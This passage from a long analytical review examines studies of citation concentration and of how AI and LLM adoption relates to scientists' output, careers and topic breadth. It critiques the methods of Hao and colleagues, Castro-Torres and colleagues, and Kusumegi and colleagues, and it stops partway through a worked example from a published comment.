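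Verstak and colleagues noted that most digitisation of old volumes and the move to search engines that rank by relevance instead of date happened in the second half of the period they studied. They concluded that easier searching had raised the share of older citations more than the growing number of new papers had lowered it. The timing fits, but they had no comparison group. References had been getting older since the mid-1960s, long before any of these tools existed. And the share of older citations barely changed in chemistry or engineering, whose researchers could use the same search engines.

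### Concentration among scientists

Citations can also become concentrated on certain people. Mathias Wullum Nielsen and Jens Peter Andersen tested for this in *Global citation inequality is on the rise* (2021). They analysed 26 million articles from 2000 to 2015 by 4 million authors in the natural and medical sciences, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Research literature increasingly dominated by a few 'elite researchers'*. The most-cited 1% of authors received 14% of citations in 2000 and 21% in 2015, Times Higher Education reported in *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* (2021).

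Citations can become concentrated among fewer scientists even while they spread across more papers. Suppose four scientists each write one paper alone, and each paper gets ten citations. Every scientist has a quarter of the total. If one of them also co-authors two of the others' papers, that scientist's share rises to half, whether co-authors each get full credit for a citation or split it equally. The four papers still have ten citations each. The number of authors per paper did rise over the period. Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite* mentions larger teams, big data and better computational techniques as possible causes of the concentration, but adds that establishing the link would take more research.

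Preprints are papers that authors post online before or without journal publication. *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025) reports that citations are more unequal among preprints than among journal articles, even after controls for age and average citations. The comparison doesn't measure change over time, and it can't show that online access causes the difference, because preprints and journal articles differ in many ways besides how readers get them.

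Citations can spread out and concentrate at the same time. *The narrowing of literature use and the restricted mobility of papers* (Varga, 2022) found that a growing proportion of the literature receives at least a few citations, while the top papers take a growing share of the total, a trend that goes back to 1970. For example, suppose that five of ten papers have 20 citations each and the rest have none. Later, one paper has 55 citations and the other nine have 5 each. The share of papers with a citation has doubled to 100%, but the leading paper's share of citations has risen from 20% to 55%, and the Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration, has risen from 0.20 to about 0.33. Kim and colleagues saw a milder version of this in health research after the mid-2000s. Growth in the literature cannot easily explain the concentration, because growth lowers the usual measures of it. Varga also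 found that a paper's past citations have become a better predictor of its later popularity, so a paper that starts slowly is less likely to find readers later.

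## What AI-using scientists gain in output, citations and careers

The 2026 study introduced at the start concerns scientists who use AI in their own research, whereas the studies above concern how scientists find and cite earlier work. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) released a preprint, *Artificial Intelligence Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus*, in December 2024, and *Nature* published the final version in January 2026. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers left out computer science and mathematics, where people develop AI methods, to study what happens when other scientists adopt them.

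### How the study identifies AI papers

OpenAlex does not record whether a paper used AI, so Hao and colleagues trained a classifier to identify papers that did. They started from BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt to classify text. They trained one copy on titles and another on abstracts, then averaged the two results.

A classifier learns from labelled examples, and the team used the place of publication as a rough label instead of labelling thousands of papers by hand. In the first stage, the positive examples were papers from the six disciplines published in eight well-known AI journals and conferences, and the negative examples were a random 1% of the other papers.

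In the second stage, the team ran this first classifier over the whole database to find more AI venues. A venue qualified if it had more than 100 papers and their average probability of being AI papers was above 80%, or if its name included "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence". In the preprint, this raised the number of positive examples from 26,165 to 31,311, and the team used the new set for a second round of training.

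The classifier therefore picks out papers whose titles and abstracts resemble those in AI venues. It can miss a paper that mentions its neural network only in the methods section. It can also wrongly label a paper as AI research because of stray words, as it did with a paper on communicating "deep uncertainty" in climate-change assessments, where it gave a lot of weight to "deep" and "representing".

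Twelve people with experience in AI research checked the results on 1,320 papers. They agreed with one another almost perfectly, and the classifier's F1 score against their labels was 0.875. F1 combines precision, the share of papers labelled as AI that really are, with recall, the share of real AI papers that the classifier finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision and recall are both 0.875, one in eight papers labelled as AI is mislabelled, and the classifier misses one in eight actual AI papers.

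This score does not apply directly to the full 41.3 million papers, because AI papers must have been far more common in the checked sample. The classifier labelled only 0.75% of the full set as AI-augmented, and at that rate 1,320 papers picked at random would include about ten that used AI. But one group of 16 geology papers in the sample had an F1 of 0.941, which is only possible with eight correctly labelled AI papers and one error, so about half the group used AI.

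A sample like this is a poor guide to how many AI papers the classifier missed in the whole database. If 1% of the papers it rejected used AI, it missed about 410,000, which is more than it found. Missed papers would put some AI users in the comparison group, which would usually make the differences between the groups look smaller than they are.

### What counts as AI

Most of the AI in the study is not the kind that people now chat with. Hao and colleagues searched the abstracts of the AI-augmented papers for the names of methods. The three most common in selected periods were:

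| Period | Most common AI methods |
|---|---|
| 1991–2000 | Artificial neural networks, principal component analysis, expert systems |
| 2006–2010 | Support vector machines, artificial neural networks, principal component analysis |
| 2016–2020 | Convolutional neural networks, support vector machines, random forests |
| 2025 | Convolutional neural networks, support vector machines, large language models |

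A support vector machine sorts data into categories by finding the boundary that best separates them. Principal component analysis summarises many variables in a few, and many scientists would simply call it statistics. Convolutional neural networks are mostly used on images, such as medical scans.

Large language models were the sixth most common method in 2023, the fourth in 2024 and the third in 2025. But papers published since the start of 2023 make up only about 12% of the sample. A scientist who asks a chatbot to polish a draft doesn't count as using AI here unless the title or abstract suggests it. The results are therefore mainly about machine learning as a research method, and they provide little evidence about AI as a writing or reading assistant.

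### More papers and more citations

AI-augmented papers received, on average, 98.7% more citations a year than other papers. Much of this came from a small number of highly cited papers, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical AI paper gains. The number of citations needed to be in the top 1% was 152% higher for AI papers, and for the top 5% it was 48% higher. The share of papers with fewer than three citations a year was only about 2.5% lower for AI papers.

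The citation advantage of AI papers lasted for decades after publication, and it remained when the team removed reviews, editorials and similar items. They also looked at papers with "nano" in the title to see whether any fashionable technology would show the same pattern. Citations to the nano papers eventually fell to the level of other papers, whereas AI papers stayed ahead.

The differences between scientists were larger. Among 5.4 million researchers, those who had adopted AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who had not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Most of the citation gap comes from publishing more papers, since adopters received about 1.6 times as many citations per paper (4.84 divided by 3.02).

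The gap in output was smaller among researchers who had published in at least five consecutive years. In this group, AI adopters published 2.40 times as many papers as non-adopters and received 3.88 times as many citations. Part of the original gap therefore came from comparing adopters with people who publish only occasionally.

### Earlier leadership and smaller teams

To study careers, Hao and colleagues treated a paper's last author as the project leader, the usual convention in these fields. This doesn't work when authors are listed alphabetically, so they checked how common such lists are. About 16.9% of papers list authors alphabetically, but 15.3% would do so by chance, so only 1.6% seem to do it on purpose.

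They called scientists "junior" until their first paper as last author and "established" afterwards, and followed 2.3 million who started as junior. To estimate how long junior scientists take to become established, they assumed a constant rate of transition λ, which gives an average time of 1/λ + 1 years. The estimate was 7.33 years for those who used AI and 8.70 for those who did not, a difference of 1.37 years.

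Junior scientists who used AI also had a 45% chance of becoming established, 13.64% higher than those who didn't. The evidence for this is weaker, because the reported p-values are below 0.2 in four of the six disciplines, while researchers usually look for a value below 0.05 before ruling out chance.

AI papers had smaller teams:

| Average number per paper | Other papers | AI papers | Difference |
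|---|---|---|---|
| Junior scientists | 2.89 | 1.99 | −31% |
| Established scientists | 4.01 | 3.58 | −11% |
| Whole team | 6.90 | 5.57 | −19% |

AI papers may have smaller teams because AI does work that junior scientists used to do. Or they may more often report projects that need few people, such as analysing an existing dataset instead of running a laboratory experiment. Comparing average team sizes cannot distinguish between these explanations.

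Smaller teams also make it easier to become a leader as the study defines it. Every paper has one last author, so if the order is random, a member of a team of 5.57 has an 18% chance of being last author, compared with 14.5% in a team of 6.90. Publishing more papers also gives a scientist more chances. Earlier leadership may therefore result partly from the differences in output and team size, so we shouldn't count it as a completely separate benefit.

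The career advantages varied by region, gender and ethnicity. AI users in North America and the Asia-Pacific region were less likely than non-users to stop publishing, but the difference was much smaller in Africa and South America. It was also smaller for women than for men, and for Black researchers than for white and Asian researchers, although the team inferred gender and ethnicity from names.

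None of these career results apply to generative AI specifically. Careers take years to observe, and Hao and colleagues said too little time had passed since 2023 to repeat this part of the analysis.

### Changes from the preprint

Some of the main figures changed a lot between the two versions:

| | 2024 preprint | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the sample | 67.9 million | 41.3 million |
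| Careers followed | 3.5 million | 2.3 million |
| Adopters' papers per year, relative to others | 1.67 times | 3.02 times |
| Time saved in becoming a leader | About 4 years | 1.37 years |
| Reduction in team size | 1.50 people | 1.33 people |

Between the preprint and the final version, the advantage in output grew while the advantage in career speed shrank by about two-thirds. One change in method was that the final version counted someone as having left science after three years without a publication, instead of two. This probably isn't the main reason for the smaller career advantage, because the team also tried two and four years in the final version and got similar results.

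The change in the sample is a more likely cause. Removing more than 26 million papers changes how many papers each author appears to have written and when each career appears to begin, and the removed papers may not have been spread evenly between adopters and others. Every result kept the same direction, but the sizes evidently depend on choices about the data that have nothing to do with AI.

### Prolific authors are more likely to count as adopters

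The threefold difference in output is not good evidence for the claim, made at the opening of Physics World's report on the study, that using AI "increases scientists' productivity and impact". Hao and colleagues divided scientists by whether they had published AI-augmented papers, so one such paper is enough to make someone an adopter. The more papers someone writes, the more likely it is that at least one of them uses AI.

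Suppose that every paper has the same 0.75% chance of being AI-augmented, whoever writes it. The chance that an author of *n* papers counts as an adopter is then

1 − 0.9925ⁿ

This is 4% for an author of 5 papers and 31% for an author of 50. If nine in ten authors in a field wrote 5 papers and the tenth wrote 50 over a career of the same length, adopters would average about 27 papers each and the others about 8. Adopters would appear 3.2 times as productive, even though AI had no effect on anyone's output.

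The example is invented, and it comes close to the real figure of 3.02 partly by luck. Real AI papers cluster among people who use AI repeatedly, which weakens the effect. But the example shows that a gap of this size could arise even if AI made no one more productive.

The same problem affects the results on leaving science. Someone who quits after three papers has had few chances to publish one that uses AI, so people with short careers tend to fall into the non-AI group.

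### Comparing scientists with similar early careers

Hao and colleagues recognised that successful scientists might simply be more likely to adopt AI. To test this, they took 11,019 scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers and compared them with 1,926 who never used it but had received similar numbers of citations in their first three years. They made a similar comparison for output. By the tenth year, the results were:

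| Advantage of AI users | All scientists | Similar early careers, tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 202% more | 9.61% more |
| Citations per year | 384% more | 24.45% more |

They found the same pattern for 9,837 scientists who adopted AI in their fifth year.

This comparison is much better than the original because both groups had similar records when the first group adopted AI, and a scientist who adopts in year three can't have been counted as an adopter because of papers written in year eight. The advantage in output falls to about a twentieth of its original size. The two columns cover different groups of people, so we can't attribute the whole drop to selection, but selection and the definition of an adopter probably explain most of the threefold gap.

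Hao and colleagues concluded from this comparison that adopting AI "itself contributes" to the later advantages. Elsewhere they mostly describe AI as "associated with" better results, and they include a caveat about causation in their discussion. The caveat is needed because two scientists with equal citations after three years can still differ in other ways, such as mathematical training or funding, that affect how much they publish later even without AI.

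A less obvious problem is that the comparison group includes only people who never used AI, and nobody could have known in year three who they would be. Someone who went on to write 50 papers had more chances to publish one with AI, and so be excluded from the group, than someone who wrote 5. The group therefore contains too many people who published little after year three. This makes the AI users look better by comparison, so the true effect of AI on output may well be smaller than 9.61%. A fairer comparison would include everyone who had not used AI by year three, whether or not they did so later.

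## Whether AI-using papers cover fewer topics

Hao and colleagues found that, in all six disciplines they studied, AI-augmented papers covered a narrower range of topics than other papers did. This finding is the basis for the claim in their title that AI tools "contract science's focus".

### How they measured the range of subjects

Hao and colleagues placed each paper by subject using SPECTER 2.0, a language model for scientific text. Its developers trained it on citations, so that papers which cite each other tend to lie close together. For a sample of *n* papers at positions p₁ to pₙ, the centre is

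c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

and the knowledge extent is the straight-line distance from there to the farthest paper:

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

If each paper had two coordinates instead of 768, three papers might lie at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 3). Their centre is (2, 1), and their distances from it are 2.2, 4.1 and 2.8. The knowledge extent is the largest of these distances, 4.1. Hao and colleagues call this a "diameter", but it is closer to a radius.

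A larger sample usually has a larger extent, because it has more chances to include an unusual paper. Non-AI papers outnumber AI-augmented ones by more than 130 to 1, so comparing the whole groups would have made the AI papers look narrow whatever their subjects. To avoid this, Hao and colleagues drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random in each discipline, calculated the extent of each sample, and repeated this 1,000 times. They adapted the idea from an earlier measure, cognitive extent, which counts the distinct phrases in a fixed number of papers.

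### Narrower in every discipline

The median knowledge extent of the AI samples was 4.63% smaller than that of the non-AI samples. Hao and colleagues also divided the disciplines into more than 200 subfields, and AI papers had the smaller extent in over 70% of them. AI papers also had lower entropy in all six disciplines, which means they were more concentrated in certain areas.

The direction is the same in all six results, but the AI and non-AI samples overlap a lot in at least one discipline. The weakest result has a test statistic of 84.05. With 1,000 samples per group, this means that about 60% of the non-AI samples lie above the overall median, compared with about 40% of the AI samples. The p-values are all below 0.001, but they are not very informative, because drawing more samples from the same papers would make them even smaller.

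Hao and colleagues tried several variations, and the AI papers came out narrower each time:

- They measured the angle between papers instead of the straight-line distance.
- They compressed the 768 coordinates to 135, which kept 90% of the variation.
- They used only the 23.6 million papers that also appear in Web of Science.
- They used only the 4.8 million papers published since the start of 2023.

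The reported 4.63% reduction is in knowledge extent, which is a distance, not a volume or a count of topics. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that AI adoption shrinks the "collective volume of scientific topics studied" by 4.63%, and the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* adds the word "overall". If 4.63% were the reduction in the radius of a ball in 768 dimensions, the smaller ball would have less than a trillionth of the larger one's volume, and science obviously did not shrink that much. The number of topics could be the same in both groups.

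### Differences in age

Hao and colleagues sampled papers by discipline but did not match them by year. AI papers are mostly recent, and their share of all papers grew about 11-fold in geology and 52-fold in biology between 1980 and 2025. A random sample of non-AI papers therefore includes more work from the 1980s and 1990s, on subjects and in language that have since gone out of use. That sample would tend to be broader than a sample of recent papers even if AI did not influence anyone's choice of subject.

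Comparing only papers published since 2023 mostly avoids this problem, because both groups then come from the same short period. The AI-using papers were still narrower, although Hao and colleagues warn that the results for these years may be less statistically significant.

AI papers usually cover a narrower range of topics than other papers in the same subfield, though up to 30% of subfields are exceptions. Differences between subfields therefore can't be the whole explanation. If AI papers in medicine were mostly about radiology, they would cover a narrower range than medicine as a whole, but not necessarily a narrower range than other radiology papers.

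### One unusual paper can set the result

Knowledge extent depends on a single paper in each sample of 1,000, so a few unusual records can have a large effect. Reviews, editorials, letters and similar items made up 9% of the papers in the citation analysis, and some of the database's 41 million records are assigned to the wrong discipline. The AI group should contain fewer of these unusual records, because papers had to resemble research from AI journals and conferences to be included in it.

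Suppose that one in every 1,000 non-AI records lies far from everything else. About 63% of the non-AI samples would contain at least one such record, which is enough to raise the median extent. The AI samples would then look narrower even if ordinary papers in the two groups were equally spread out.

The entropy results make it unlikely that outliers explain the whole difference, because entropy depends on where all the papers lie and one outlier among 1,000 hardly changes it. These results support the claim that AI-using papers are clustered more closely, but not the figure of 4.63%.

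### Similar methods or similar subjects

A harder problem is that the classifier and the embedding model use the same text. Any group of papers selected for having similar abstracts will tend to score as narrow. For example, biology papers whose abstracts describe an electron microscope would probably have more similar embeddings than biology papers in general, even if the microscopes were used on every kind of organism.

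Two papers about unrelated diseases can both mention convolutional neural networks, training data and accuracy on a test set. The distance between them then partly reflects their method, so a smaller distance doesn't necessarily mean that the diseases are more similar.

*Oil & Water?* (Duede, Dolan and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on how strong this pull is. The study applied the same embedding model to about 77 million papers from 20 fields. It counted a paper as "AI-engaged" if its abstract contained at least one term from a list of AI terms compiled with specialists' help, so the count includes papers that only discuss AI. For each field and year, it then calculated the average position of the AI-engaged papers and that of the other papers.

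On a scale where 1 means that two averages point in the same direction, the AI-engaged papers scored 0.71 for similarity to AI papers in computer science, and the other papers scored 0.56. In the six disciplines that Hao and colleagues studied, the similarities changed as follows between 1985 and 2023:

| Discipline | AI papers and computer science AI papers | Other papers and computer science AI papers | AI papers and other papers in the discipline |
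|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +37% | +25% | −6% |
| Chemistry | +43% | +14% | −6% |
| Materials science | +43% | +5% | −10% |
| Physics | +29% | +10% | −5% |
| Biology | +28% | +15% | −2% |
| Geology | +27% | +13% | −9% |

AI papers in disciplines from chemistry to geology have thus become more like computer scientists' AI papers and less like other papers in their own disciplines. Either shared method vocabulary or a real shift towards questions that suit computation would produce this pattern, and the averages can't distinguish between the two. The gap within disciplines is also small, with an average similarity of 0.94 between a field's AI papers and its other papers across all 20 fields.

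Duede and colleagues compared only the average positions of groups of papers, and a group's average can shift a long way without the group getting any narrower. Their results therefore support the concern about vocabulary but don't confirm that AI papers cover fewer subjects.

Researchers could test whether shared method names make AI papers look narrower by deleting those names from abstracts before embedding them, or by measuring the knowledge extent of papers that share some other technique. The papers with "nano" in the title, which Hao and colleagues used as a comparison for citations, would be a suitable group. If they were also about 5% narrower than the rest, the AI result would be much weaker evidence that AI itself narrows the topics papers cover.

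### The effect on all of science

A narrow group of papers narrows science as a whole only if it displaces other work. Even if every AI paper had displaced an ordinary one, the effect so far would be tiny. A random sample of 1,000 of the 41.3 million papers would include only seven or eight AI papers. Replacing these with the papers they displaced would change the sample's knowledge extent only if one of the displaced papers was the farthest from the centre, which would happen in fewer than one sample in a hundred.

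The overall loss would grow as AI papers become more common, but by this measure it would reach the full 4.63% only if papers like today's AI papers replaced all the others.

A direct test would be to measure the spread of all papers in each subfield over time and see whether it fell more in the subfields that adopted AI faster. Hao and colleagues did not report such a test.

Across 252 subfields, Hao and colleagues found almost no correlation between knowledge extent, their measure of breadth, and either average citations or disruption, a score that is high when later papers cite a work without also citing the earlier work it built on. They concluded that breadth does no harm and probably helps. The first claim is reasonable, but a correlation near zero gives no more reason to think that breadth helps than that it hurts.

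AI papers had lower disruption scores than other papers. Hao and colleagues take this to mean that AI papers mostly develop existing fields rather than start new ones. The result fits their account of the narrowing but doesn't depend on the embeddings.

### A wider range of citing papers

Hao and colleagues also measured the distance between each paper and the farthest paper citing it, taking citing papers in order of publication. This distance was 3.46% larger for AI papers than for others, whereas the work that builds on AI papers might be expected to stay close to the original if AI research leads into a few crowded areas.

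This result complicates the claim of narrowing, because an individual AI paper seems to be useful to a slightly wider range of later work than a non-AI paper. The narrowness of AI research must therefore come from where the AI papers start, since Hao and colleagues accept that it can't come from a smaller range of work growing out of each paper.

### Fewer citations among the citing papers

They then looked for a different kind of contraction, in how much the citing papers cite one another. If *n* papers cite the same earlier work, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of them, and in each pair the later paper could cite the earlier one. If *k* of these citations occur, follow-on engagement is

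EG = 2k / (n(n − 1))

Engagement measures how often papers that cite the same study also cite each other. Five such papers form ten pairs, and if one paper cites the other in three of those pairs, engagement is 30%. Engagement was 22% lower for papers citing AI research than for papers citing other research.

Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many papers cite a popular AI paper but rarely cite each other. They expect new papers in an emerging field to build on one another instead. The finding is compatible with their interpretation, but there are more ordinary explanations.

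One possible explanation for the lower engagement among papers that cite the same work is that they cover a wider range of subjects. If a cardiologist and a seismologist both use the same image-recognition method, they have no reason to cite each other. Lower engagement would then reflect the work's usefulness in unrelated areas rather than crowding.

The number of citations a paper receives also affects its measured engagement. If each citing paper cites two of the others on average, engagement is 40% with 11 citing papers but 20% with 21, even though each paper cites just as many of the others. The formula doesn't correct for this, and AI papers receive almost twice as many citations a year as other papers. Some of the 22% gap could therefore come from popularity alone, unless the comparison is between papers with equal numbers of citations.

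Earlier research also found that more ambiguous works attract more engagement among the papers that cite them, presumably because there is more to argue about. A paper that introduces a clear, reusable method might therefore get less discussion. The measure covers only citations between papers. The abstract describes the result as a 22% fall in scientists' "engagement with one another", which could suggest less collaboration or conversation, but the study measured neither in this comparison.

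### Whether papers overlap more

To connect low engagement with duplicated effort, Hao and colleagues examined 590 million pairs of papers that cite the same earlier work. In 52 million pairs, one paper also cites the other. The typical distance between the two papers' embeddings was 18% larger in the other pairs, partly because the embedding model was trained to place papers closer together when one cites the other.

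The pattern reversed for the closest pairs, where the nearest papers that did not cite each other were 77% closer than the nearest papers that did. Hao and colleagues suggest that scientists who are unaware of one another sometimes do overlapping work. That surely happens, but there were also ten times as many pairs without a citation, and the smallest distance in a larger set tends to be smaller. A conference paper and its later journal version could also be almost no distance apart without either citing the other.

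The analysis also didn't divide the pairs into AI and non-AI research. Its results describe papers in general that don't cite each other, so they only indirectly support the claim that AI leads to more overlapping work.

### More unequal citations

Citations to AI papers were also more concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754, compared with 0.690 for other papers. The top 22% of AI papers received 80% of the citations to AI papers, and the top 54% received 95%.

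The higher average number of citations to AI papers can't explain their higher Gini coefficient, because more citations usually lower it. The age of the papers might explain some of the difference. Many recent papers have no citations yet, which raises the coefficient in a group with a lot of recent work. Citation concentration is also a separate matter from the range of subjects the papers cover.

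### AI papers and data-rich topics

Hao and colleagues think that AI papers cluster where there are plenty of data to analyse. To test this, they sorted the papers in their sample into 1,883 topics and looked for traits that correlate with a high share of AI papers. They estimated how much data each topic has from how often words such as "data" and "dataset" appear in its titles and abstracts.

| Characteristic of the topic | Correlation with the share of AI papers |
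|---|---|
| Data-related words, 1980–2014 | 0.24 |
| Data-related words, 2015–2022 | 0.36 |
| Data-related words, since 2023 | 0.43 |
| Average citations of non-AI papers | Between −0.1 and 0.1 |
| Average disruption of non-AI papers | Between −0.1 and 0.1 |
| Priority for funding AI papers | Between −0.1 and 0.1 |

If AI were mainly drawing scientists towards topics that had already proved fruitful, its share should be higher in topics where non-AI papers are well cited, but no such link appears. The funding measure uses 31 million grant acknowledgements to compare how likely AI papers in a topic are to have funding with how likely AI papers in general are to have it, so a topic could have large budgets for all kinds of research and still score near zero.

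The correlation with data is plausible, but the measure is crude because it counts words, not data. Researchers working on a topic with huge archives may rarely use the word "dataset", while AI papers use it routinely. Hao and colleagues calculated the citation and disruption scores from non-AI papers only, but they describe the word count as covering papers within each topic and don't mention that restriction. If the count includes AI papers, a topic with more of them will score higher partly because of how their authors write.

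Even taken at face value, a correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variation in AI use between topics, so most of the variation has some other source. The correlation also can't show that data attract scientists to a topic. To show that, researchers need cases where a large amount of data became available for reasons unrelated to the scientists' plans.

Hao and colleagues were too quick to rule out another explanation, that AI papers form a closed group on subjects of their own. They rejected it because non-AI papers cite AI papers more often than other AI papers do. But more than 99% of the papers in the sample are non-AI papers, so they would supply most of the citations to almost any group.

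They also divided the topics into ten tiers by each characteristic and repeated the comparison within each tier. AI papers had a smaller knowledge extent in every tier. If abundant data were the only reason for the clustering, comparing topics with similar amounts of data should have removed much of the difference. The difference remained, which suggests that something else, possibly including the shared vocabulary, also keeps AI papers close together.

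### A second study with a different classifier

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) tested for topic concentration in a much larger set of records, 227 million OpenAlex works published between 1960 and 2024. It divided them into 46 fields, including the social sciences, the humanities and computer science. The set contains books, chapters, dissertations and preprints as well as articles.

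Their classifier is meant to separate papers that use AI from papers that only mention it. In the first step, a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, extracts the sentences about methods from an abstract. In the second, it uses only those sentences to list the methods and determine whether any involve AI. This makes the classifier less likely to count a commentary on AI in medicine as a use of AI. The work took about 92 hours on 96 graphics processors.

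Five people checked a sample of 911 abstracts, with three people reading each one. The classifier had a precision of 83% and a recall of 96% against the labels they agreed on. Its F1 score was 0.89, close to the 0.875 of the classifier that Hao and colleagues used. The readers agreed on whether the methods involved AI only about 75% of the time, so what counts as using AI is much less clear than the near-perfect agreement in the earlier study suggests.

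For every 100 works in the sample that really used AI, the classifier used by Castro-Torres and colleagues missed about 4 and wrongly added about 20, based on their own precision and recall. This contradicts their argument that they are unlikely to have overestimated AI use because the classifier missed AI works more often than it wrongly added them.

A larger source of error is that many authors don't mention AI in the abstract. Castro-Torres and colleagues also ran the classifier on the methods sections of about 348,000 articles from the journal *PLOS ONE*. It detected AI in 7.6% of the articles, compared with 2.1% when run on only the abstracts. They didn't check the methods-section results for false positives, but if those results are roughly right, less than a third of AI use can be detected from abstracts.

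The earlier study relied on titles and abstracts, so it probably missed many such papers too. In the papers that both studies count as AI research, AI was important enough to mention up front, and these papers may well be more alike than AI-using papers in general.

### Concentration in the top five topics

Castro-Torres and colleagues measured concentration as the share of a field's works that fall into its five most common topics. They calculated it separately for works that use AI, works that use other methods and works that report no method. In most fields, the share was about 20 percentage points higher for the AI works. The gap was in the same direction but smaller in agricultural and biological sciences, education, computer science and nursing. Shannon entropy, adjusted for differences in the number of topics, was also lower for AI works.

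These measures avoid some weaknesses of knowledge extent. A single unusual paper can't affect the share of works in the top five topics, and the result doesn't depend on distances in an embedding. Works that used non-AI methods were also about as diverse as works without any reported method, so the concentration isn't just a feature of empirical research.

The comparison is still not quite fair to AI, because "non-AI methods" includes everything from interviews to spectroscopy, and any single family of methods suits some topics better than others. To test whether AI is unusually concentrated, we would need to compare it with another single family, such as genome sequencing or randomised trials. The topic shares are also not adjusted for year of publication, so a few topics that grew quickly at the same time as AI could account for some of the gap.

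The study is also not fully independent of the first one, because both use OpenAlex. In addition, topic labels can reflect methods as well as subjects. Hao and colleagues list "Artificial Intelligence" and "Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition" among the most common labels for AI papers in the natural sciences. A cancer study and a study of rock samples could receive the same label because both analyse images.

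Other results suggest that AI papers also have sources and methods in common. Almost 75% of AI papers cite computer science research, compared with less than 30% of other papers. Except in a few health fields, they are no more likely than other papers to cite research from the remaining outside fields. Between a third and a half of AI papers also mention linear models such as ordinary regression, compared with about a quarter of papers that use other methods. Castro-Torres and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has not transformed how scientists analyse data, although researchers may often include a regression only to show that their AI model performs better.

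### Citations and retractions

The second study, like the first, found that AI works attract more citations. In most fields, they were more likely than other works to receive at least one citation within three years, even after adjustment for publication type, year and language. The gap between AI works and works that report no method was more than 20 percentage points in most fields. Castro-Torres and colleagues call this advantage "unwarranted" in their abstract, but the study didn't measure the works' quality, and in their conclusion they say only that it isn't clear whether the gap is justified.

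They also found higher retraction rates, which the first study didn't examine:

| Domain | Where AI works had the highest retraction rate |
|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | Every field |
| Health sciences | Every field except veterinary science |
| Life sciences | 6 of 10 fields |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4 of 17 fields |

Dentistry had one of the smaller gaps, with 0.92 retractions per 1,000 AI works and 0.44 per 1,000 others. In education, the gap was about 12 per 1,000. A few large batches of retractions could produce a gap that size in a single field, so it may reflect particular journals more than AI. The higher rates are mostly in fields that borrow AI methods, while fields that also develop them show little or no difference.

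### Whether the concentration is temporary

In both studies, papers that report using AI are concentrated on fewer topics than other papers. Hao and colleagues interpret this as science contracting towards data-rich problems, while Castro-Torres and colleagues think scientists have so far applied AI only where it fits most easily, leaving most of its possible uses untapped. The differences between AI papers and others at one point in time are consistent with both interpretations.

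The share of papers that use AI is growing. Among works that report a method, it reached 10.7% in the physical sciences and engineering in 2024, 4.4% in the life sciences and 3.8% in the health sciences. If AI is spreading to new topics as it grows, the range of topics in AI papers should gradually approach that of the rest of science. If it is drawing scientists into the same few topics, the range of topics across all of science should eventually shrink.

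Duede and colleagues found some evidence that AI use is spreading across journals and conferences. For each field and year, they calculated a Gini coefficient for the share of AI papers in each journal or conference and subtracted it from 1, so a higher score means a more even spread. The score rose rapidly in every field during the decade to 2022. It averaged only 0.15 over the period from 1985, so AI papers started out heavily concentrated in a few venues.

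Some of that rise would have happened even if authors had picked journals at random throughout. When a field publishes only a handful of AI papers, most of its journals can't have any, so the score has to be low. The share of AI papers grew about 13-fold between 1985 and 2022, which would have raised the score by itself. AI papers did spread across journals, but it isn't clear how much further than growth alone would produce. Castro-Torres and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that AI papers are less varied than others, but the study compared average positions, which can't establish that.

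## What scientists read and cite after adopting language models

The AI-using papers discussed so far mostly apply machine learning to data. Large language models (LLMs) could also affect the breadth of science by changing how researchers find and write about earlier work. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They concluded that LLM users draw on more diverse sources, which seems to contradict Evans's finding for online journals.

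### Inferring LLM use from abstracts

The preprints came from three archives: arXiv (1.2 million, including physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (221,000, in biology) and the Social Science Research Network, or SSRN (676,000, in the social sciences, law and the humanities). To identify LLM use, Kusumegi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and counted how often each word appeared in the two versions. They used these counts to estimate what share of the sentences in each later abstract came from an LLM.

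For example, suppose a word appears in 2% of human sentences and 10% of sentences rewritten by an LLM. If it appears in 6% of the sentences in a new text, the best estimate from that word alone is that an LLM wrote half of the text's sentences. The detector combines many words, and it flagged any abstract with an estimated LLM share above 10%.

An author counted as an adopter from the month of their first flagged preprint. The comparison group was authors with no flagged preprints, each given a random start date. Authors in both groups had posted at least four papers between 2018 and 2021. The analysis left out arXiv papers in the main AI categories, where output was growing quickly for other reasons. It used difference-in-differences with author fixed effects and month fixed effects.

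### More preprints per author

Relative to non-adopters, scientists who adopted LLMs increased their output by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The largest gain, 89.3%, was among bioRxiv authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. This fits the idea that LLMs save the most time for people writing in a second language.

With a stricter detection threshold of 50% instead of 10%, the estimates fell to 20.1%, 15.8% and 42.5%. Kusumegi and colleagues think this is because a strict detector misses an author's early LLM use, so part of the gain appears before the supposed date of adoption.

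Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that dating adoption from an author's first flagged preprint can make output appear to rise when it hasn't. Suppose an author posts a preprint in half of all months, and the detector flags one preprint in five at random. In ten typical months, the author posts nothing in five, an unflagged preprint in four and a flagged one in the last. The months before the first flag include only the first two kinds, so the author posts in four-ninths of them, or 44%. Afterwards the author posts at the usual rate of 50%, so output appears to rise by an eighth.

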